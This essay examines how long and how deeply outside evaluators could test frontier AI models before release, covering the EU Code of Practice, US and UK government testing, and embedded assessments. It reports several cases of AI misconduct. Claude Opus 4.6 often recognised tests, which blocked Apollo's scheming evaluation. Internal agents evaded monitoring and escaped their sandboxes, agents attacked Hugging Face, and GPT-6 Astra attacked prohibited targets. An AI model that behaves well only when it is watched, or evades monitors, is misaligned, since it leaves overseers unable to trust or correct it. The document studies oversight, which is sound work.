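Most of the proposed security measures are ordinary practice in other industries. Evaluators could get accounts that expire automatically and only the information their task requires, while the company logs what they open. They could read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. For the model itself, Charnock and colleagues propose a controlled interface. The o3 pilot resembled this, with METR supplying the classifier and OpenAI running it, but OpenAI also chose which results to hand over. An interface that returned every result to the evaluator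 would remove that weakness.

Cryptographic tools and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that neither side can inspect alone, could eventually let evaluators analyse a model without seeing its secrets. For now they are too slow for the largest computations, and some enclaves need all parties online at the same time.

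## July 2025 to spring 2026: the 20-working-day standard and the windows testers got

On 10 July 2025, the European Union published a Code of Practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which set 20 business days as the time testers should have. Evaluators used the same number that year in a standard of their own. But in the nine months after the Code appeared, most of the testers whose testing windows are public had 10 business days or less.

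### Whom the Code binds

The 20-working-day standard is in Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models.

Companies sign the Code voluntarily. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, until European standards take effect, a company can follow the Code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

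The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine these companies only from August 2026, so none of them risked a fine when they ran the tests described here.

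### What "appropriate" leaves open

The drafters asked signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. As an example, they wrote that at least 20 business days is appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" lets a company argue that its test is an exception, so the wording is weaker than the mandatory minimum that Charnock and colleagues take it to be.

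The Code also provides for enough computing power to do long, parallel and repeated runs, and for engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that would make scores too low. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test questions without permission. UK AISI had asked for this restriction in 2024.

The provisions on model access are vaguer. Appendix 3.4 lists activations, gradients, raw output scores, the chain of thought and a helpful-only version, but companies have to share them only "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what the companies accept as the best methods at the time. If no company lets outsiders read activations, a company that refuses can claim to follow best practice.

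The definition of "model" also leaves a gap. It covers the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A checkpoint from the middle of post-training doesn't clearly fit any of these, so a company might give testers a full four weeks with a version quite different from the one it releases.

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend financially on the company. Apollo Research charges the companies it tests, and it is unclear from the definition whether a fee makes it dependent.

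### The evaluators' standard and the three access levels

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, came from the AI Evaluator Forum, and staff of METR and SecureBio helped write it. In the wording miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when a system is "substantially novel". This claim is narrower than the Code's because it covers only new kinds of system. Evaluators would benefit from longer access, but they also know best how long the work takes. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 also requires enough technical access to assess whatever the test is about, and recommends fine-tuning access where ordinary users can fine-tune the model.

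Charnock and colleagues tried to make the Code's wording more precise by matching each of its three standards to one of their access levels:

- AL1 matches best practice. It combines the fuller form of black-box access, with the chain of thought and a helpful-only version, with a list of the safeguards and brief statements about the company's own test results. Evaluators have at least 20 business days.
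- AL2 matches the state of the art. It adds grey-box tools, such as fine-tuning, and a detailed description of the company's test methods. The time is again at least 20 business days.
- AL3 matches the more innovative standard. It adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports with transcripts. Evaluators have more than 20 business days because these methods are new and there is more to study.

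The argument for AL1 draws on the Code's rules for the period after release, which say that evaluators should get the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards and see its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues reason that giving this access before release costs a company about as much and is about as risky, so a company that can do it after release can do it before.

Their case for AL2 as the state of the art is weaker. They show that companies have offered its main parts at various times, but some of their examples are features that OpenAI offered to ordinary customers in 2023, such as its fine-tuning service. They cite no pre-launch test in which an evaluator had all of these parts together. They still think AL2 is clearly feasible, because controlled interfaces and contracts could handle most of the remaining security risk. They also say others may reasonably read the Code differently.

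Even AL1, the lowest level, requires the full 20 days, and very few of the tests that evaluators actually ran came close.

### The tests of autumn 2025

Most of the dates and durations below come from system cards and METR's reports, as miclchen quotes them.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 29 September 2025. UK AISI had received an early snapshot the previous Monday, which left it five working days. Apollo also tested a snapshot. Charnock and colleagues put both testers' time at "less than a week" in one place and at one week in another. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

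UK AISI looked for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts at self-preservation, and for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It changed key features of its test scenarios to check its findings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety practices, reports that the outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic then tried to reproduce on the snapshots and on the final versions. This takes little effort and helps address the difference between tested and released versions, although the company does the checking.

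In November OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR received the first checkpoint on 4 November and shared preliminary findings on 14 November, a span of nine weekdays that METR describes as two weeks of work. It had evaluated GPT-5 that summer, so it could probably reuse much of its preparation.

UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on 13 November. These were probably calendar days, six of them weekdays, because eight working days would have run into 24 November, the day Anthropic launched the model. CAISI had one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

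### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. CAISI again had a week to test it, and UK AISI had three working days. AISI estimates that three working days is enough for light automated tests but not for the quality checks and reporting that should follow.

Apollo received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January. That left eight weekdays before the launch, and according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than that.

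Apollo tests for scheming by putting a model in an invented situation that gives it a reason to deceive someone and watching what it does. This works only if the model behaves as it would in real use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model very often wrote that it was probably in a test. A scheming model that suspects a test has every reason to behave well, so its behaviour would have looked the same to Apollo as an honest model's.

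Some made-up numbers show how much evidence a tester loses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that a schemer deceives people in 80% of scenarios it believes are real. If the model never suspects a test, one clean result lowers the chance that it is a schemer to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose that a schemer recognises nine scenarios in ten as tests and behaves well in all of those. It then deceives in only 8% of scenarios (0.1 × 0.8), so it gives a clean result 92% of the time:

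(0.1 × 0.92) / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9) ≈ 0.093

The chance has fallen from 10% to 9.3%, so Apollo has learned almost nothing from the test. Running many more scenarios of the same kind would help only a little if the model recognises the same ones each time.

Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage". Anthropic launched the model without one from Apollo.

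Such experiments might use scenarios realistic enough that the model takes them for real work. Testers might also suppress the model's sense that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. That requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators did not have. Anthropic has this access and reported its own work on inhibiting evaluation awareness.

Commentators disagreed about how serious this was. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on LessWrong, blamed evaluation awareness for the lack of results and complained that Anthropic had buried the matter as a procedural footnote. That explanation omits the shortage of time, since evaluation awareness made the old tests uninformative and Apollo had no time to build new ones. Four weeks might have been enough, though nobody has shown that a tester can reliably get around the problem in that time.

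The blogger thezvi was less alarmed in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He quoted Anthropic's finding that, by its own measure, the model mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 had, though Anthropic added that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use without saying so. He agreed with Anthropic that this ability was not yet distorting the results much. But he expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less, which would give testers less warning than Apollo had.

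Apollo was right, I think, not to publish a weak clean result, because readers would probably have taken it for reassurance.

SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which gave it six weekdays for both. Many biology tests use questions and expert baselines prepared before access opens, so a short window limits them less. Apollo cannot prepare in the same way if the next model may recognize Apollo's existing scenarios as tests.

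### What the companies reported

In its index, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the Code's provisions on outside testing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The companies gave quite different figures for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before a launch:

- OpenAI reported between two and three weeks, which fits METR's account of GPT-5.
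- Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks.
- xAI reported more than five weeks, without naming the evaluators.

Anthropic's entry doesn't include a testing duration, and neither does the entry for Z.ai, a Chinese developer that reported working with a research academy under China's industry ministry. The institute found nothing on outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Two months later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer contradicts this, and Google's may too. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they could easily have missed a private test. But outsiders can't check xAI's claim because the company does not name the evaluators.

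A long window can also come with shallow access. Google's testers could switch off the safety filters but had only black-box access and a limited number of queries. Google's own experts then rated how harmful the outputs were and wrote the internal reports. OpenAI and xAI both gave outside testers a helpful-only or base model. OpenAI's outside tests ended after the model was in broad use inside the company, while xAI said its tests ended before its model was in broad internal use.

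### The documented windows

The table combines miclchen's list with figures from the Future of Life Institute and from Charnock and colleagues. The weekday counts include both end dates and any public holidays. Where only a duration is public, a week counts as five weekdays.

| Model and launch | Tester | Access | Weekdays | Share of 20 days | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ARC and 50+ experts | Programme of about 7 months; individual windows not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Early versions |
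| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown | Unknown | February 2024 checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | Programme from early March; individual windows not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Various snapshots |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 | 45% | Not stated |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | 25% | Not stated |
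| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work in one week | 5 | 25% | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | 11 to 15 | 55–75% | Earlier checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | 5 | 25% | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed groups | 3 to 5 weeks (longest) | 15 to 25 | 75–125% | Preview version |
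| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unnamed groups | Over 5 weeks (longest) | Over 25 | Over 125% | Final round on the released version, according to xAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, from 10 July | 15 | 75% | Pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Prompt-injection red team | 2 weeks | 10 | 50% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | A week or less; UK AISI from 22 September | 5 at most | 25% at most | Early snapshots |
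| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November, or "two weeks" | 9 to 10 | 45–50% | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | 30% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 | 25% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 15% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 | 25% | Not stated |
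| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | From 24 January; end not stated | Under 8 | Under 40% | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% | Two pre-release checkpoints |

The median window is five weekdays, a quarter of the Code's 20 working days. This excludes the two survey answers, Apollo's open-ended window and the three rows without a figure. The longest window with a named tester was METR's for GPT-5. It opened on the day the Commission published the Code, so the Code cannot have caused it, and every dated window after it was shorter.

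These figures do not show that a company broke the Code. A company that gave one tester a short window may have given another a longer one, and many windows are undisclosed. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside groups that tested GPT-5, including the red team of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, but the table has only two windows for that model. The missing windows could be longer or shorter than the known ones, since testers may be more likely to mention a window that was too short, and companies one that was generous.

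The table also mixes the time between first access and launch with the time testers spent evaluating. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its launch, and the period from 10 July to the eve of the launch contains exactly 20 weekdays. Counting only from first access to launch would therefore suggest that OpenAI met the standard, but METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the launch. A count of working days also leaves out how many people were testing and how often the company replaced the checkpoint.

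miclchen only spot-checked the list and advises readers to consult the original documents. An entry could be off by a day or two, but that would not bring a five-day window close to 20.

### The case for short windows on minor updates

Companies now release new versions so often that a full test of each would take up much of the time between releases. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 73 days apart. A 20-business-day test would last 28 calendar days, or 38% of that gap. If the new model differs little from the old one, evaluators could repeat their existing tests in a few days and look for changes.

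The EU drafters accepted a version of this argument. A signatory needs no outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause severe harm.
2. The model scores no higher than an already assessed model on lightweight tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
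3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors. Charnock and colleagues are stricter because they suggest AL1 for minor updates, and AL1 still includes 20 business days. AEF-1 is closer to the EU's position because its figure applies only to substantially novel systems.

If each update could score two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capabilities without losing its exemption, five updates could add ten points without any outside evaluation. The Code appears to prevent this, because the model used for comparison must have gone through the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code. A company therefore cannot use one exempted model to justify exempting the next.

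Minor updates are harder to identify in advance. Opus 4.6 had the version number of a small update, so a company could have taken it for one. But Apollo found that it could learn little about the model from its existing tests, and a lightweight capability test would not have revealed that. The company also makes the comparison itself, so outsiders could confirm that it was safe to skip testing a new model only by testing it themselves.

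## May to November 2026: governments and who tests first

Before 2026, the companies largely chose which governments saw a new model before release. That year the US government pushed harder to see models first. It widened its testing agreements in May and set up a second scheme centered on its security agencies over the summer. In September, according to Politico, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their new models until American officials had tested them.

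### CAISI's agreements with five companies

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered testing before and after release, and joint research. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI therefore had arrangements with five developers, but not with Meta, which had stayed out in 2024.

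NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes some of the access that UK AISI had asked for in 2024. According to the announcement, developers "frequently", though not necessarily always, give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. It does not mention fine-tuning, the chain of thought, a model's internals or a minimum testing window.

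The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. Classified settings let testers use secret knowledge of weapons or of weaknesses in government networks, which they could not safely enter into a company's ordinary API. But outsiders usually cannot read the results or check the method.

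NIST said CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The total is hard to interpret because it seems to combine tests done before and after release, and NIST did not name the models. NIST also did not say what counts as an evaluation, so two days of automated tests and a month of expert work might each count as one.

No federal law required companies to submit their models. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not covered every frontier company or provided for public transparency about the tests. It also listed a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Under the agreements, CAISI's findings were meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements",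 so each company could decide what to do about a bad result.

### Executive Order 14409

A month later, on 2 June, President Trump signed an order that created another route for government testing. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company had released it only to selected organisations. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in late May but cancelled at the last minute. He told reporters that he disliked parts of it and worried that it would weaken the United States in competition with China.

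*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to prepare a classified method of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In the same period, they also had to prepare a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to the strongest models, called "covered frontier models".

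The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, after consulting other officials, and developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. Coverage depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for "incremental version numbers", as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported.

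Outsiders cannot see the threshold the NSA uses. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, assess the evaluation standards, because they do not depend on money from AI developers. There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, since publishing it could show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous. But cleared reviewers from outside the NSA could check it without publishing it, which the federation's proposal would allow.

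Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many news reports instead described this as 30 days before public release. For a model like Mythos, which went to partners first, the government could have access well over a month before the public did.

Sacks wrote that White House lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days. That is 20 to 22 weekdays, so a full American review would last about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days. But the EU figure is a minimum for most evaluations, whereas the American wording is "up to 30 days", which would also cover a developer that gave the government access for only three days.

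An earlier draft had a 90-day review period. Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because the government review could run alongside companies' other pre-launch work, letting them release on schedule. His worry about delay had some basis, since a 90-day review of Claude Opus 4.6, had it qualified, would have had to start before its predecessor was on sale. But if the review runs alongside the company's final work, the government is likely to test a model that is still changing, and the order doesn't require companies to provide the final version.

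**Who tests.** The order gives "the Federal Government" access to covered models but does not name an agency to test them. The NSA sets the threshold, and the three lead agencies design the framework with other agencies. CAISI does not appear in the order. The lead agencies only have to consult its parent, NIST, through the commerce secretary.

The section on testing sets no consequence for a bad result. Under its own terms, it cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials could still warn the company or ask it to delay the release.

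Also in June, the government used other powers to impose temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both models. So a company that received a worrying result under the voluntary framework could not assume that the government would only advise.

### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* quoted an official confirming this but gave no details of the contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of what frontier models could do in a cyberattack, which matches the order.

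The White House briefed companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor also noted that a company left out of the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to join the scheme without being able to read it.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive".

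The secrecy makes the framework hard to compare with CAISI's agreements. The order covers only cyber capabilities and only models above the NSA's threshold, while the agreements cover national security risks more widely and include tests after release. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, its main effect may have been to move control towards the security agencies.

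Officials were already fighting over that control in June. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that some thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. They blamed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to get more resources. Companies may well have preferred a civilian tester they knew, because security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release.

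The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer refused to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

### Britain loses early access and regains it

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of approved partners without giving UK AISI access beforehand. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the Financial Times. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

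Some of them also suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story, adds that nobody had confirmed this and that Anthropic declined to comment. At the launch, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible.

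Later in September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The wording was careful, because it would be true even if AISI did not test a model as important as Mythos 5.1.

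On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. About two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, made the request. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

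A senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". According to Mint, the official also said that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before it let partner countries have the models.

The first reason was much the same as Meta's in 2024 for dealing mainly with the American institute. In 2026 the US government was making the argument, which made it much harder for a company to ignore, especially after the June export restrictions.

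The second reason is more about safety. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each new organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. But the model's ability to find flaws is also a reason for Britain to want it early. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Waiting for the United States to finish its review may leave British defenders less time to find and fix such flaws before the model is widely available.

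A second government's tests can also find what the first one missed. When the two institutes tested the same models in 2024, they ran different tasks and sometimes reached different conclusions about a model's strengths. If AISI is allowed to start only after the American review, its testing time depends on how long the Americans leave before launch.

The official said this was the policy for "every" frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's statement that the June framework was supposed to leave out incremental versions. Opus 5.5 looks like an incremental version from its number, though Sacks was describing the review framework and the official was describing when foreign governments could have a model. AISI's early access to Astra fits the policy better, because OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review. Perhaps that review had finished and OpenAI was then free to share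 the model.

The same rule does not fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Selected American organisations were already using the model, so the US government had presumably had its chance to test it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the American request as the reason. That is plausible, particularly if the White House also wanted time to secure American systems. Anthropic may also have held back on its own initiative after the June restrictions. According to Bloomberg, it gave AISI no explanation.

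Britain avoided a public quarrel, with its spokespeople saying that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that the country would keep working with the United States. Narayan lobbied privately for a change. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented when Reuters published *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

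Narayan confirmed the change the next day in a speech in London. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives talk. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Based on ministers' conversations, he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

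After the reversal, companies could again share models with AISI if they wished, as they could before September, but Britain still had no right to receive them. Britain had relied on the companies' goodwill since 2023, and the episode showed that its access also depended on the US government not objecting.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI had access to Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, before OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported AISI's results on 28 September. In simulated environments, Astra sometimes attacked targets that its instructions prohibited, and did so considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

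With these filters off, AISI could see what the model would do if the filters failed. But the results don't describe Astra as ordinary customers use it, because the filters are one of its main protections.

The length of the test is less clear. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, in an article of 9 September, that "only last week" AISI had tested Astra before its public release. Read literally, this means at least some of the testing took place in the week of the launch. That week had only two working days before the Thursday launch, because Monday 31 August was a public holiday in England. The spokesperson may equally have meant that the release was that week and the testing earlier.

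AISI published its results 25 days after the release began. The public had waited about as long in 2024, when the two institutes published their findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 days after its launch. OpenAI may have had AISI's findings much sooner, but customers deciding in early September whether to use Astra did not yet have AISI's published account.

### CAISI stops publishing

The American institute, CAISI, produced no comparable public report because it had stopped publishing by then. In June, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to halt public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's order. They also told it to take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

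The halt sounded temporary, but it continued after the framework was completed in August. That month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that CAISI was still not publishing its research. PBS News ran the same story as *AP sources* (2026).

CAISI had also lost two directors within about four months. The first, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted only days in April. The Associated Press wrote that he was fired, while the Wall Street Journal wrote that the White House asked him to resign and that some officials connected this with the White House's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had presented the May agreements, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).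 The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to use Trump's preferred term for AI. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Few evaluators can build new tests for five companies' models on $10 million a year, and experts from other agencies can fill only part of the gap.

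Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

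More money would help, but it wouldn't address the critics' concern. When CAISI published, outside researchers could compare its results with the British institute's and challenge its methods. Without publication, they would be unlikely to notice if someone softened a finding. The reported White House request in September would have made this worse, because the one government institute still publishing results would have had to wait for a government that kept its own results private.

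Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy. He thought this drew attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, was unsure what government testing was for if officials also encouraged the largest companies to build their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September, when he presented the voluntary White House Accord. OpenAI and Anthropic were already promoting the work of independent evaluation firms.

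## July to November 2026: evaluators working inside the companies

Some evaluators doubted that the weeks before release were the right time to test a model. METR made this case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It accepted that a system built around pre-deployment testing makes sense if AI is like most products, whose harms come mainly from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a powerful model can endanger the public before any customer uses it. Someone could steal the model, or the methods for building one like it, and a test before launch does little about that because the theft could happen earlier. Employees could also misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. METR thought that society probably does not want a few people to decide how to use extremely powerful systems.

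By 2026 the companies' own AI agents had become a third worry. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical work and to automate parts of their research. Some of these internal agents had evaded monitoring, escaped their closed test environments and reached the internet. A tester with API access to a checkpoint can see how the model behaves in the tester's own set-up, but not whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved during internal use.

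Charnock, who had also led the work on the three access levels, and his new co-authors therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working on its premises. The evaluators should have the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior researchers on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

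METR's early-2026 report on several companies was a step in this direction. METR assessed each company rather than a single model, and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a launch was near. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

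### Two visits to OpenAI

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, a period of 16 weekdays. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its own agents.

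A Reuters story carried by CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, gives the terms:

- The researchers could study OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff.
- They had an escort on site and worked on devices that OpenAI issued, which never left the premises.
- OpenAI received a private report of 61 pages, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary.
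- OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

The researchers found weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it was up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. The public summary came out on 22 October, 72 days after the visit ended, and by then the system had changed.

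OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private, since a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help a person or a model evade it. The rule against disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a sentence, a whole finding or nothing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The two nonprofits also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

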